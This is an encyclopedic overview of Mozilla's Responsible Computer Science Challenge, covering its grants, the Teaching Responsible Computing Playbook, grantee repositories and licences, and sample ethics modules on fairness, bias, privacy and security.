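# Curricula and teaching resources from the Responsible Computer Science Challenge

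## What the Challenge funded and where its materials are kept

The Responsible Computer Science Challenge is a grant programme that pays universities and colleges to put ethics into their computing courses. It is led by the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. The programme began in the United States in October 2018, later spread to Kenya, India and South Africa, and has been called the Responsible Computing Challenge since 2023. The university and college teams it funds have written course modules, programming assignments, role plays, case studies and a teachers' guide, the Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook. A module is a self-contained piece of teaching, usually one or two class sessions or a single assignment, that a teacher can add to an existing course.

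Mozilla's *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook*, edited by Kathy Pham and Atri Rudra, loosely defines responsible computing as designing computing systems with society in mind, since failing to do so can cause unintended harm.

### The problem and the first grants

The Challenge started in 2018, a bad year for the technology industry's reputation. Earlier that year, newspapers had revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Nazerian reported in *New Competition Wants to Bring Ethics to Undergraduate Computer Science Classrooms* (2018) that thirty-five technology leaders, including senior people at Instagram, Microsoft and Lyft, backed the Challenge.

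Universities already taught some computing ethics. According to *About the Team*, a page from the funded project Computing Ethics Narratives, they traditionally taught it in a single stand-alone course, which students might or might not have to take. In Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*, Paula Goldman of Omidyar Network, one of the funders, objected that when ethics is optional, students learn to see it as an afterthought rather than as part of writing code.

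Four organisations funded the Challenge: Mozilla; Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam; Schmidt Futures, set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt; and the philanthropy of Craig Newmark, founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist. They offered up to $3.5 million in two stages. In Stage 1, a team could win up to $150,000 to develop an idea and try it in existing undergraduate courses. Stage 2 offered up to $200,000 per idea to spread the most promising ones.

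The funders announced 17 Stage 1 winners in April 2019, after 19 outside judges had deliberated for three weeks. Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science* gives the total in its title, while Omidyar Network put it at $2.47 million. The winners ranged from a community college to Harvard, and their computer science programmes had between 87 and 3,650 students. Columbia University proposed an "ethical companion" to an ordinary textbook. The University at Buffalo planned to cover all four undergraduate years, from a first-year seminar on how the internet works to the final project. Bemidji State University, in Minnesota, focused mainly on teachers, proposing workshops to help staff at other institutions write and use modules.

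Pham, who co-led the Challenge for Mozilla, said the winners would release their materials and methods openly so that other institutions could adapt them. The announcement did not specify a licence, and grantees have since published under terms that vary considerably.

By the time the Playbook came out in May 2021, Mozilla counted $3.5 million in grants to 19 colleges and universities. The number of institutions is probably larger because the University of Utah's project had partners at Haverford College and Brown University.

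### Embedded ethics

The Challenge mostly funded embedded ethics, which means teaching ethics inside technical courses, either in place of a separate ethics course or alongside one. This is part of a wider change in the field, which *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from teaching professional codes of conduct and risk management.

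One grant went to Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, which existed before the Challenge and used the money to expand. The programme pairs the computer scientist who teaches a course with a philosophy PhD student, and together they develop a module for that course. In CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, the topic of one module came out of discussions with the professor, David Malan, and the preceptor, Carter Zenke. Short ethics sessions in weeks 0, 2, 5 and 7 prepared students for the module, which asked them to think about the ethical decisions in their own final projects, according to a teaching file from Harvard Embedded EthiCS (2023). By late 2022 Harvard was also testing a version in which the computer science teacher leads a well-developed module and a postdoctoral researcher assists.

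Part of the appeal of putting a module in a required course is that it reaches every student, including those who would never choose an ethics elective. Students also consider the ethical question alongside the technique that raises it. But this approach places a burden on teachers. In its review of the first cohort, Mozilla reported that some teachers at Santa Clara University were eager to take part but felt they lacked the expertise. Researchers at the University of Colorado, Boulder, found that instructors were generally positive about including ethics but faced specific barriers to doing so.

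A single session also leaves little room for sustained work, which is a reason to keep a separate course as well. Data science students at the University of California, Berkeley encounter ethical questions in their technical homework and must also take Data 104, a course on the human contexts and ethics of data. Students in Data 104 spend much of a semester on one 1,000-word paper, with a proposal, an annotated bibliography and peer review before the final version, according to Boenig-Liptsin's *Learning Outcomes and Assessments*.

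Mozilla still favours embedding ethics in the curriculum. Its *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* for 2026 excludes proposals for stand-alone ethics courses that are not integrated into the curriculum. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, whose study of embedded ethics modules received Challenge funding, warn that embedding has become popular faster than evidence for it has accumulated.

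### Later cohorts

In August 2022 Mozilla announced that it would expand the Challenge to Kenya and India with help from USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency. Mozilla changed the programme's name in 2023. Its wiki explains that "computer science" had become too narrow for a programme meant to include the humanities, social sciences, design and law. The numbers in this table come from the wiki's list of grantees, which is the fullest available.

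| Cohort | Grantees | Money |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | 17 | About $2.4 million in Stage 1 |
| Kenya, 2023 | 8 | Up to $1.2 million for Kenya and India together |
| India, 2023 | 9 | Included in the sum for Kenya |
| United States, 2023 | 15 | $2,225,000 |
| South Africa, 2025 | 8 | No sum on the wiki |
| United States, 2026 | 9 | Up to $125,000 each over two years |

The wiki lists the first group under 2018, the year of the launch. Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge* gives the joint figure for Kenya and India, and Mozilla (2023) gives the total for the second American cohort. Northeastern, Buffalo and Berkeley won again in 2023, as did the University of Maryland, Baltimore County in 2026.

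The newer projects differ more from the standard computing course. Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge* describes plans by Kirinyaga University in Kenya to teach first-year students with animated videos, and by the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati to build teaching resources from recordings of urban and rural soundscapes. The second US cohort combined computing with the humanities, library science and social sciences. For 2026, Mozilla suggested themes such as "subversion", which might link Indigenous knowledge with how programmers track versions of their code.

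The Mellon Foundation, a large American funder of the humanities, is Mozilla's partner for the 2026 grants and the only outside funder the wiki marks as current. Mozilla expected to make ten awards in that round, but the wiki lists nine grantees.

### Mozilla's two collections

Mozilla hosts two overlapping collections, and the name "Playbook" attaches to both, so a teacher who searches for it may land on either.

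Mozilla's *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook* is mainly a guide to introducing responsible computing, with advice on matters such as choosing courses and handling resistance from colleagues. People at 22 colleges and universities produced the original version, which dates from May 2021. The Playbook has 18 topics, each with named authors and its own page. The home page links to a user guide, which suggests routes through the text, and to a Teaching Materials page, which links to classroom materials.

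The later collection is Mozilla's *Curriculum Library*, an online catalogue that gives each entry a short description, the name of an institution and one of three labels: teaching materials, teaching guides or articles. The teaching materials are for use with students, such as a Harvard module on hardware backdoors or a Miami Dade College role play about facial recognition. The guides and articles are mostly relabelled sections of the Playbook, several dated 5 September 2023. Confusingly, the library's front page is titled *Responsible Computing Challenge Playbook*.

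The Library is less complete than the original. Both include "Learning Outcomes and Assessments", a section on deciding what students should be able to do and how to grade it, but Mozilla's version in the Library has only a one-line summary and the opening paragraph. It leaves out nearly all of the practical help in the original: six key questions, a seven-step checklist, Berkeley's account of how it followed the checklist for one homework assignment, the full brief for the Data 104 paper, and shorter examples from Georgia Tech and Buffalo.

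The original is therefore the place to start for advice on teaching, although it no longer has two of the twenty sections it launched with. One of these is "Engaging with Industry", to which Santa Clara staff contributed, according to Raicu's *New Resources for Teaching Responsible Computing*. It still has an entry under "articles" in Mozilla's *Curriculum Library*.

The Library is more useful for browsing, since it lists classroom materials from many institutions in one place. Its entries are best treated as pointers to the materials. The description of Bemidji State's module on cypherpunks, the activists who promoted encryption in the 1990s, opens with menu headings from the university's website, which suggests that somebody copied the page without tidying it. Coverage is also uneven, with every item on the first two pages coming from the first US cohort or its partners. For Kenya and India,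 Mozilla's wiki links to some of the students' projects, including code and videos, which may give teachers ideas but don't replace lesson plans.

### Collections on grantees' own sites

The people who made the classroom materials usually keep the fuller versions. Bemidji State University has the clearest licensing terms. Its collection, which was online in July 2026, contains teaching modules, workshop materials and expert evaluations of more than 40 modules, all under a Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0).

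Creative Commons licences are standard permissions that authors attach to their work in advance. This one lets anyone copy, share and adapt the material if they credit the authors and note any changes (BY), do not use it mainly for commercial gain (NC), and put any adapted version they share under the same licence (SA). A lecturer may therefore rewrite a Bemidji State assignment for another programming language and post it online with credit. A publisher would need separate permission to include it in a textbook for sale. The evaluations discuss modules by various creators, and the licence on an evaluation does not cover the module being evaluated. Anderson, Burton and colleagues, in *Module Evaluations*, ask teachers who adopt a module to tell its creator and give credit.

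Santa Clara University's *Embedding Ethics into Computing Curricula*, also online in July 2026, contains a framework for ethical decisions, case studies, class activities, introductory modules and suggested learning outcomes. The module for software engineering courses from the university's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics is free, but using it in class requires written permission. Teachers should therefore check the terms of each item before handing it out.

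*Responsible Problem Solving*, the joint project of Haverford, Utah and Brown, holds slides and assignments for courses on data structures and algorithms, the usual second stage of a computing degree. The site was online in January 2026. It offers many of its assignments as both PDFs and easily edited source files, but shows no licence or date of last revision. Without a licence, ordinary copyright applies, so a teacher can read and link to the assignments but would normally need the authors' permission to publish an altered version. The Library's entry on sustainability and complexity, which names only Brown, describes lessons from this site.

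Harvard's repository is the largest of the group. By late 2022, the Embedded EthiCS team had created over 100 modules for more than 40 courses. The CS50 file dates from October 2023, after the first round of grants had ended. Explore AI Ethics, an independent directory, lists sample modules by course, level and author. Mozilla called Harvard's resources "open-access" in 2019, which means that they are free to read, but not necessarily that a teacher may republish a changed version.

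Berkeley's materials are in more than one place. The Human Contexts and Ethics Toolkit, a set of concepts from history and the social study of science, has an entry in Mozilla's *Curriculum Library*. A separate Curriculum Packages page has discussion questions, a grading rubric, and homework in the form of Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code. Some supporting documents for Data 104, including style guidelines and past students' papers, are on bCourses, the university's internal course system, so people outside Berkeley can see the assignment but not these documents.

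Unlike the other projects, Computing Ethics Narratives, from Bowdoin and Colby, is chiefly an archive of stories. Bowdoin College's *Considering the “Why” and Not Just the “How” of Computer Science* (2021) announced a website with works of fiction and hundreds of non-fiction items, from academic articles to podcasts. Users can search the archive by technology or by type of story, such as government surveillance or telemedicine. The team celebrated the launch with a public panel at Colby College in February 2022. It describes its teaching modules on a second site. Much of the material in the archive is other people's work, so a teacher who wants to show a film or assign an article has to check its terms of use.

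Mozilla required applicants for its 2026 grants, which run for two years, to agree to open licensing, such as Creative Commons. Earlier grantees had more freedom to leave the terms of reuse unspecified.

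## The Playbook and other guides for teachers

The Playbook's 32 authors and contributors include its editors, Pham, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, and Rudra, a computer science professor at the University at Buffalo. Many of the 32 had spent the previous two years changing courses at their own institutions and wanted to pass on what they had learned. They came from Jesuit and Quaker institutions as well as public universities. Several of the authors are philosophers, and the Mozilla Foundation stressed at the launch that computing staff could not have designed this kind of teaching alone. The group had already presented a version in March 2021, in a session that Mozilla Festival's *Responsible Computing Curricula* (2021) described as covering everything from classroom content to convincing deans.

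All 18 topics follow the same form. Each has a description of why the topic matters, key questions for the teaching team to discuss, a checklist of tasks, examples from particular colleges, links to outside resources and a list of related sections. Many of the examples go through the checklist item by item. However, the authors usually wrote the checklist after the college had done the work, and they warn that the two may not match perfectly. The examples therefore show what each step might look like in practice, but not whether following the checklist improves teaching.

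Few people will want to read all 18 topics. The Mozilla Foundation's *User Guide* sorts them into four routes, depending on how far the reader has already got.

| Route | Topics |
|---|---|
| Starting out | Choosing Computing Courses; Discussing Justice and Equity; Talking About Unanticipated Consequences; Working Across Disciplines; Learning Outcomes and Assessments |
| Going further | Difficult Conversations; Structured Ways of Thinking About Computing and Society; Student Team Dynamics; Service Learning; Access to Technology; Working Across Institutions |
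| Persuading colleagues | Effective Talking Points Across Audiences; Managing Resistance; Hiring, Promotion, and Tenure |
| Changing a whole department | Making Lessons Stick; Accreditation and Ethics; Broadening Participation and Responsible Computing; Conversations about Responsible Computing and Employment Choices |

"Service learning" here means coursework that students do with a community organisation. The accreditation topic is for departments that must show an outside body that their students learn some ethics.

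### Choosing a course and a partner

In "Choosing Computing Courses", Rudra compares responsible computing to "writing across the curriculum", in which students learn to write within their own subject rather than only in the English department. Computing students would likewise encounter a few ideas about responsibility repeatedly in their computing courses.

Required courses usually have little room left in the syllabus. Social questions come up more naturally in electives such as machine learning, but the students who choose them may be the ones who need the material least. A new course leaves time for uncomfortable discussions, but someone with knowledge beyond computing has to build it. Rudra also advises departments not to force unwilling colleagues to take part, because this can do more harm than good. Lectures need assignments to reinforce them, and a teacher who borrows an assignment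 may have to change its story to make it meaningful to local students.

Buffalo chose roughly one course from each of the degree's four years. The first-year seminar and the final-year project already had some ethics in them. For the second year, the team picked algorithms, a mathematical course that looked like a poor fit, to show students that ethics comes up everywhere. It chose machine learning for the third year because the course was popular. The Mozilla grant paid for staff time and for undergraduate teaching assistants, who developed the assignments over the summer of 2019. In two courses, the assistants did this almost entirely by themselves. A department without that money would struggle to copy the method.

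Most computing teachers will also need help from another field. In "Working Across Disciplines", Little, Patterson and Ricks describe a guest speaker as the easiest option, but a single visit is hard to connect to the rest of a course. A real collaboration takes more time, so they suggest that partners try something small together first. Possible partners include graduate students in the humanities, who often want the teaching experience, and the university's IT department. They advise the two teachers to agree early on who grades the work and who runs the course website, and to watch for words that their fields use differently, such as "bias", which means a statistical property in one field and a prejudice in the other.

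Philosophers and designers from Georgetown University's Ethics Lab run two or three workshops a semester with the computer science teacher. Students get credit just for completing the ethics homework, which in total counts about as much as one programming assignment, and the final exam includes an ethics question. Georgetown mostly used advanced courses because making room in introductory ones would have required the whole department to coordinate.

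### Difficult conversations

Kamara, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote the Playbook's advice on discussing subjects such as race and violence. This advice is for discussion courses, because a large introductory lecture can do little more than warn students that these subjects are coming. Computing students often don't know the relevant history, so Kamara advises teachers to assign it as reading before class. The class should also agree on norms, such as criticising an argument but not the person who made it. Students should be able to say something foolish without the others ganging up on them, and teachers should not expect Black students to lead a discussion about race.

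Kamara recommends starting with events distant from students' lives and leaving the hardest topics until last. Brown's course Algorithms for the People opens with a paper on the moral responsibilities of cryptographers. It then turns to COINTELPRO, the FBI's surveillance of protest movements between 1956 and 1971, where official records leave little doubt about what happened. Students reach Facebook's role in the mass atrocities in Myanmar only towards the end. For that topic they read a general theory of how information technology contributes to atrocities, then a history of the country, then news coverage and a report that Facebook commissioned. Students may skip the written report before especially sensitive classes, and some have.

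Brown is a favourable place to try this. Kamara acknowledges that students choose to take the elective and that Brown students tend to be liberal. A teacher with a required course and a politically mixed class could face problems that the example does not cover.

### Resistance from students and colleagues

Some students don't want the material. In "Managing Resistance", Bonham-Carter describes a data analytics class at Allegheny College in Pennsylvania that discussed how phone apps track people's location. Most students wrote thoughtful answers, but two wrote little or nothing. When the instructor asked why, they said they only wanted to write code, one for financial data and the other for games. Allegheny responded mainly by recruiting other students as "Technical Leaders", who helped design labs and ran discussions. These students had spent a summer developing ethics material for a course.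 Bonham-Carter also suggests inviting guest speakers, using science fiction, and explaining openly why the subject belongs in a computing degree.

Colleagues object for different reasons. Computing staff may feel that ethics isn't their area, a concern that workshops and ready-made materials can address. Philosophers may doubt that a "bunch of computer guys" can teach ethics, and Bonham-Carter suggests inviting them to help design the material. Similar resistance occurs outside the United States. Mozilla Foundation's *Teaching Responsible Computing Summit 2021* summarises a talk by Victoria Neumann of Lancaster University in England, where lecturers resisted material on gender and decolonisation, arguing that technology is neutral.

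In *Effective Talking Points for Different Audiences*, Vincent answers the objection that ethics is not technical by pointing out that there are usually several legal and technically valid ways to build a feature, and that ethics helps the programmer choose among them. Even deciding how a database should record gender involves such a choice. This is probably the most useful of the talking points, since it starts from a decision that programmers already have to make. Vincent's comparison of ethical thinking to a muscle that needs exercise seems less likely to convince a sceptic.

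Zegura, a computer science professor at Georgia Tech, notes in "Hiring, Promotion, and Tenure" that research universities give teaching relatively little weight in promotion decisions. She therefore advises lecturers to add ethics to a course they already teach, connect it to their research, publish the results and use the work to strengthen grant applications. Staff in teaching posts have more reason to develop new material, but they often teach classes of several hundred students and need extra help.

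The section's only example is a Georgia Tech course on technology and sustainable communities. The university gave each co-teacher full teaching credit for it. Zegura says the course played no part in anyone's hiring or promotion, so the example shows that a university can support such teaching but not that the teaching helps a career. The section also leaves out staff on short contracts.

Departments that get past these obstacles still have to decide how to divide the material among their classes. In *Making Lessons Stick*, Mentis and Ricks recommend that each class cover only one or two concepts in depth and that later classes return to them. Each teacher then has less to cover, and new students aren't expected to handle every ethical dilemma after one semester.

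### Learning outcomes and a worked example

A learning outcome is a statement of what students should be able to do after a lesson or course. Boenig-Liptsin advises teachers to write these first and plan the lesson backwards from them. A short exam question may be enough to assess a small outcome, such as knowing where a dataset came from. Assessing whether students can apply an idea such as power to a new case probably requires a longer piece of writing. Teachers need to assess discussion skills throughout the course.

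The fullest example is a homework assignment for Data 100, a data science course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students used sentiment analysis, a technique for estimating how positive or negative a text is, on President Trump's tweets. The method gives words a score and combines the scores, which is useful for large amounts of text but can go wrong when a word's meaning depends on its context. The Berkeley team's work on the assignment followed the seven items of the checklist:

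1. Set goals. Data 100 mainly teaches technical skills using real data. The team wanted the homework to show what such analysis means in the world, and to make the technical material more engaging.
2. Write learning outcomes. Students should know how to do sentiment analysis and how it applies to social media. They should see how data science can help to investigate politics and public communication. They should also recognise that a word's sentiment depends on context, and understand how combining scores affects what the result says about the text's meaning and tone.
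3. Develop a rubric, which is a table of criteria and levels for grading work that has no single right answer. Undergraduate assistants would do the grading and might not know the ethical material, so the team described what full-credit and partial-credit answers could look like. The emphasis was on making an attempt and showing some thought. Students received hints after the questions.
4. Build the assignment up in stages. It began with the technique and gradually introduced the political context and harder questions about what was at stake. Discussion questions at the end allowed the instructor to continue in class.
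5. Change the course where necessary. The team gave guest lectures, advised the assistants on grading and encouraged instructors to make time for discussing more than the code. It also talked to the programme's administrators about larger changes.
6. Get feedback from experts outside computing. The team consulted former students, teaching assistants, instructors and administrators.
7. Observe and revise. The team changed the homework every semester to suit different instructors, online teaching and events. Trump's tweets meant something different during the autumn 2020 election than they did the following spring, and the team thought the assignment had to acknowledge this openly.

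The sixth step is the weakest part of the example, because most of the people consulted already belonged to the course or the programme. Boenig-Liptsin reports that the revisions made the homework significantly more effective, but gives no measurements. The example is still the Playbook's most useful for a teacher who has to write an assignment, because it covers practical matters such as how a grader should treat a half-finished answer.

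In Data 104, Berkeley students write a 1,000-word "vignette" that explains one social or ethical problem in data science to a specific audience. It can be an opinion piece for a newspaper, a memo to a company's employees or a policy paper for legislators or regulators. In the Playbook's version, the work runs from 1 March, when a 300-word proposal is due, to 10 May, and the bibliography must have at least ten sources. Students are meant to clarify the problem and point to promising ways of addressing it, rather than look for a simple solution, which would be unrealistic at that length.

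The University at Buffalo tried to grade its ethics assignments with a new rubric, but the rubric didn't work. The team concluded that the problem was in the assignments, which discussed ethical issues but never required students to analyse them. It rewrote the assignments using the rubric as a guide, then taught the criteria to students in the final-year project course before grading with them. A teacher can check for the same problem before giving out an assignment by looking for the sentence in the instructions that would make students produce the reasoning that earns marks under the rubric.

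### What has changed since 2021

Mozilla calls the Playbook a starting point and a living document, and invites readers to send additions. It acknowledges that everyone who wrote the Playbook was based in the United States, and particularly welcomes contributors from elsewhere. The list of topics has only shrunk so far, and a copy from 2024 already had the current 18. All the authors on Mozilla's current list belonged to the 2021 group, even though the Challenge has since expanded abroad.

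The list no longer includes "Engaging with Industry" or "Manage Teaching Team". Both pages still exist, and the section on resistance still lists the industry page as related reading, but someone browsing the topics would not find either.

Delgado, Gabb and Raicu recommend inviting engineers to speak on panels or judge student competitions, which a university can do without taking a company's money. They also suggest involving academics whose expertise might counter the company representatives' claims. In 2020, Santa Clara University added an optional ethical analysis, with its own prize, to a 24-hour programming competition. Of the 27 final teams, 12 submitted one, and others had wanted to but were too short of time and sleep.

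Cytron and Das note in *Manage Teaching Team* that the people who help teach computing may not be qualified to lead or grade ethical discussions, a problem that also arose with the Berkeley homework. A department can hire from other fields or train its own staff, and they think it will need to do both. They also give a formula from Washington University in St. Louis for the number of assistants. A course with *N* students needs about *N*/2 hours of help a week, so it needs *N*/10 assistants working five hours each.

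No current topic has generative AI in its title. Vincent's section comes closest, mentioning a program that might generate hateful text and a student event about OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Advice on finding a partner or calming a discussion goes out of date slowly, but teachers will need to look elsewhere for how to set a written ethics assignment when every student has a chatbot. The vignette would need rethinking for the same reason. A newer guide by Doore and colleagues, including Rudra, covers both adding responsible computing to core subjects and teaching it in dedicated courses.

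### Workshops, training and communities

Bemidji State University's materials are for a workshop that pairs computer scientists with colleagues from the humanities and social sciences. The *Workshop Outline* (2022) has participants reflect beforehand on their own worldview and how it affects their teaching. The leaders then act out a disagreement. Staff at earlier sessions often thought of computing ethics as little more than plagiarism, so in the sample role play one colleague challenges another about relying on exams. Each pair finishes by rewriting one of the computer scientist's past lectures or assignments to include a social or ethical issue. The university provides a template called Proactive CARE for adding reflection to most programming assignments, and a rubric for grading the students' work.

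Another college could run the workshop from this outline, but it would need two confident leaders and would have to find its own reading on critical pedagogy, because the outline has only a placeholder for that link. Bemidji State last edited the outline in February 2023, and there is little sign of further development.

Georgia Tech concentrated on teaching assistants, who write and grade much of the coursework in large departments. At its workshops, they learn current ways of teaching ethics and then have time to design an activity for their own course. Georgia Tech held the first workshop online with Mozilla, and staff from nearby Georgia State University attended. Google later gave the two universities more than $394,000 over three years to develop training that others could use, according to Georgia Tech.

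The work has also moved into research. MacDonald, Zegura and colleagues (2023) presented it at a computing education conference in *Developing Community Support for Computing Ethics Teaching Assistants*. In February 2025, Barkhuff, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argued in *Exploring the Humanistic Role of Computer Science Teaching Assistants across Diverse Institutions* that training should emphasise the roles and values that human assistants bring. At Berkeley, Ventura Benitez and Yan (2025) examine how assistants can connect the technical and social sides of a course in *Scaling Responsible Data Science Education*. Training for assistants is one of the few parts of the original effort with clear signs of activity well after the first grants.

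Harvard's version is more intensive. Cytron and Das describe a "Teaching Lab" that met for two and a half hours every week, where philosophy PhD students tried out their modules on colleagues from both departments. Each PhD student typically worked with three courses a semester. A postdoctoral fellow watched every module, in person or on video, and discussed the results of a short student survey with the person who taught it. Few universities could afford this, but a department could have its teachers rehearse a module before teaching it.

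Santa Clara University's resource site suits a teacher working alone. Besides class materials, Raicu mentions short videos and three ethics cases in virtual reality. One seven-minute video explains how to run an evening case discussion for students. Vincent advises organizers of these events to keep the case to two pages and the event to about an hour, provide food, and reserve five minutes for feedback before anyone leaves.

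Mozilla also set up a Global Community of Practice, open to industry practitioners and education researchers as well as university staff. Its summit in July 2021 drew more than 200 registrants from over 15 countries and included 30 three-minute talks and group discussions on Playbook topics. Recordings and written summaries are available. It is unclear whether the group still meets, but Mozilla still lists communities of practice as part of the Challenge. It also now runs Education Assemblies as part of its training for students and staff who work between computing and the humanities. Mozilla's own programme, which has a new group of American grantees in 2026, is the most clearly active source of support and the most likely place for a teacher to find colleagues doing the same work now.

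## What the course modules and assignments teach

The Challenge's classroom materials range from a few questions at the end of a programming exercise to a two-week project on racism in computing. Some grantees provide slides, data and a rubric, while others offer a good idea but leave teachers to make the materials themselves.

### Algorithmic bias and fairness

Washington University in St. Louis introduces fairness through the problem of dividing a cake. Before the pandemic, instructors taught this problem in the introductory computer science course alongside a biased auction, according to Mozilla. The cake stands for anything people can divide, such as land or time, and each person may value different parts of it.

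The simplest method for two people is "one cuts, the other chooses". Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Ann and Ben each divide 100 points between the two flavors. Ann gives the chocolate 80 points and the vanilla 20. Ben gives the chocolate 40 and the vanilla 60. Ann doesn't know Ben's tastes, so she cuts two pieces that she values equally.

| Piece | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
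|---|---|---|
| Five-eighths of the chocolate | 50 | 25 |
| The rest of the chocolate and all the vanilla | 50 | 75 |

Ben takes the second piece and Ann keeps the first. Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives two standard tests of fairness in his lecture slides. A division is proportional if each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total value by their own estimate. It is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share. Ann and Ben's division passes both tests, but it isn't equitable, because that would require them to put the same value on their own shares. Ron Cytron, who led the Challenge project, had already taught all three ideas in *Cake Cutting Algorithms* (2012), an advanced course at Washington University.

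The Challenge lesson uses a more elaborate method, Austin's procedure, which has two moving knives. With the chocolate on the left, one knife starts at the left edge and the other moves right until Ann says that the slice between them is worth 50 to her. She then moves both knives to the right, always keeping 50 points between them. Ben values the first slice at 25. If the right knife reached the right edge, the slice would be everything outside the first one, worth 75 to Ben. The slice must therefore be worth exactly 50 to him at some point in between, and he says stop when it is. In this example, the knives are then a quarter and three-quarters of the way across.

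Ann and Ben now both value each share at 50. Compared with cutting and choosing, Ben has lost 25 points and Ann has gained nothing, so a class could discuss whether the equal result is fairer.

Mozilla's *Algorithmic fairness* describes Austin's procedure as fair even if the parties try to cheat, which is true in the sense that an honest player can always get half by their own estimate. But cheating or inside knowledge can sometimes help a player in fair division. If Ann knew Ben's tastes in the first method, she could cut between the flavours. Ben would choose the vanilla, worth 60 to him, and leave her all the chocolate, worth 80 to her. Procaccia points out in *Cake Cutting* that it is hard to design methods that are both efficient and immune to manipulation.

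The auction illustrates the same point more clearly. It is probably the bidding exercise on Washington University's page, in which a student and a computer divide a piano and a pot of gold. Each bids what the items are worth to them, and each item goes to the higher bidder. Some of the gold then changes hands until both shares are worth the same according to their owners' bids. For example, the student might value the items at 50 points each, while the computer values the piano at 30 and the gold at 70. If both bid honestly, the student gets the piano and a sixth of the gold, and each side ends up with about 58 points.

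The exercise then shows the student the computer's bids. The student can now bid 31 for the piano and 69 for the gold. This still wins the piano, but because the bid for it is so low, the method also awards the student 28% of the gold as compensation. The rules are the same, but with access to the computer's data, the student ends up with 64 points to the computer's 50, measured by their true values.

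Washington University also planned a lab session in which students would vote on the music for three 20-minute slots. The majority's favourite wins every slot, which is meant to make the other students angry enough to design a fairer voting system. The instructor then connects this to school board elections in Ferguson, Missouri, where cumulative voting resolved a similar problem by letting people put several votes on one candidate. In another planned exercise, students would apply for loans and investigate why a program trained on biased data rejected reasonable requests. The page, a work in progress from 2019, has videos and short explanations but no rubric.

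A college admissions assignment from the University of Colorado, Boulder deals with how a program might disadvantage people whom its designers overlooked. Cake cutting can't show this because it assumes that everyone has been included and has an equal claim. *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* (Fiesler, Friske and colleagues, 2021) describes how assignments like this one replaced ordinary exercises in three introductory courses, one with about 700 students. The admissions assignment teaches students to work with lists and files. They receive a file of fictional applicants with grades, test scores, a measure of course difficulty, and a "demonstrated interest" score based on actions such as opening the college's emails. Their program combines these using fixed weights and prints a list of recommended applicants.

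Students then look for applicants whose scores are unfair. An applicant might score zero for interest because they have no computer at home, or have excellent grades but one bad test day. Students write more code to find such outliers, then hold a class discussion about bias and how much of the decision to leave to a program. They hand in only the code, and the Colorado team left the ethical part ungraded because large classes often rely on automatic grading. Teachers can get the assignment in Python or C++, with supplementary materials.

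A later Colorado assignment, described in *This Applies to the Real World* (Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler, 2023), does require written work. It uses Catter, a fictional social network for cats that wants to remove all mentions of dogs. Students first write a filter for the word "dog". The dogs get round it with spellings such as "dawg", so students add a list of banned words, and finally use sentiment analysis to remove negative posts about cats. They then watch a talk on how keyword filters miss hateful speech, answer questions about the weaknesses of their code and find a related news article. The silly setting lets a class discuss moderation without writing code that handles real hate speech.

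*Responsible Problem Solving* has material for the next courses in a typical degree. Its data structures assignments assume that students program in Java.

| Subject | Where it fits | What students do | What the teacher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Start of data structures | Write classes and lists for data on risk assessments | Two-part assignment, cleaned data, two short videos, background notes |
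| Elections | Lessons on trees and heaps | Build both structures around polling data | Two-part assignment |
| Search engines | After students have built one | Consider whom its design affects, including users of non-English characters | Questions to add to the project |
| Data integrity | After building changeable and unchangeable versions of a structure | Compare what each means for the reliability of data | Questions to add to the assignment |
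| Matching and greedy algorithms | Algorithms course | Solve problems that include the effects on people | Homework to accompany a standard textbook |

The criminal justice assignment needs the most preparation. Before they start to program, students watch a 90-second video, read "Machine Bias", a ProPublica investigation into software that predicts reoffending, and then watch a Haverford student explain how courts use such predictions. The search and data integrity questions are much easier to adopt, because the teacher keeps the existing project and adds a discussion of it.

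### Privacy and security

Colorado's other early assignment introduces privacy to beginners who are learning "if" statements. Students write a program that chooses adverts for users of a social network. The first function shows dog food to dog owners. The second uses a person's number of friends to guess whether they are an extrovert, and so whether they would prefer an advert with a dog or a cat. The third uses postcode and age to guess whether they can afford expensive products. By the end, students have written code that infers things users never disclosed. The discussion covers Cambridge Analytica and whether the retailer Target could work out that a customer was pregnant.

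Santa Clara University's case suits a cybersecurity course and involves no programming. Houshmand (2020), in *A Look at Privacy and Security Issues in Online Meetings*, wrote it in May 2020, when classes had moved online. Students read an ethical framework from the university's Markkula Center and a *Forbes* article reporting that Zoom, the video-meeting company, sometimes generated encryption keys in China. They answer four questions in writing:

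1. Which people or groups did Zoom's decisions affect? Students must name at least five.
2. What ethical issues appear through each of the framework's five approaches, such as rights and justice? One or two sentences on each are enough.
3. Would they have decided differently as members of Zoom's security team?
4. After reading a technical report from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which of Zoom's practices surprised them?

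The fourth question also asks whether students could have spotted any of the problems themselves, which is different from surprise and probably deserves its own question. The teacher gets a two-page sheet with links to the readings, but no model answers. Houshmand suggests that in-person classes discuss the first two questions in small groups.

Bemidji State University's *Crypto and Cypherpunk Ethics* (2022) uses the cypherpunks' arguments to explore who should be able to read encrypted messages and how personal privacy conflicts with national security. The module has two lessons, each with a reading and a handout of questions, as well as small-group work. The teacher gets an overview, an instructor's guide and slides. Reviewers for the university suggest using it in courses on cryptography, cybersecurity or technology law. The teacher can collect students' answers to the reading questions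 but has to decide how to grade them.

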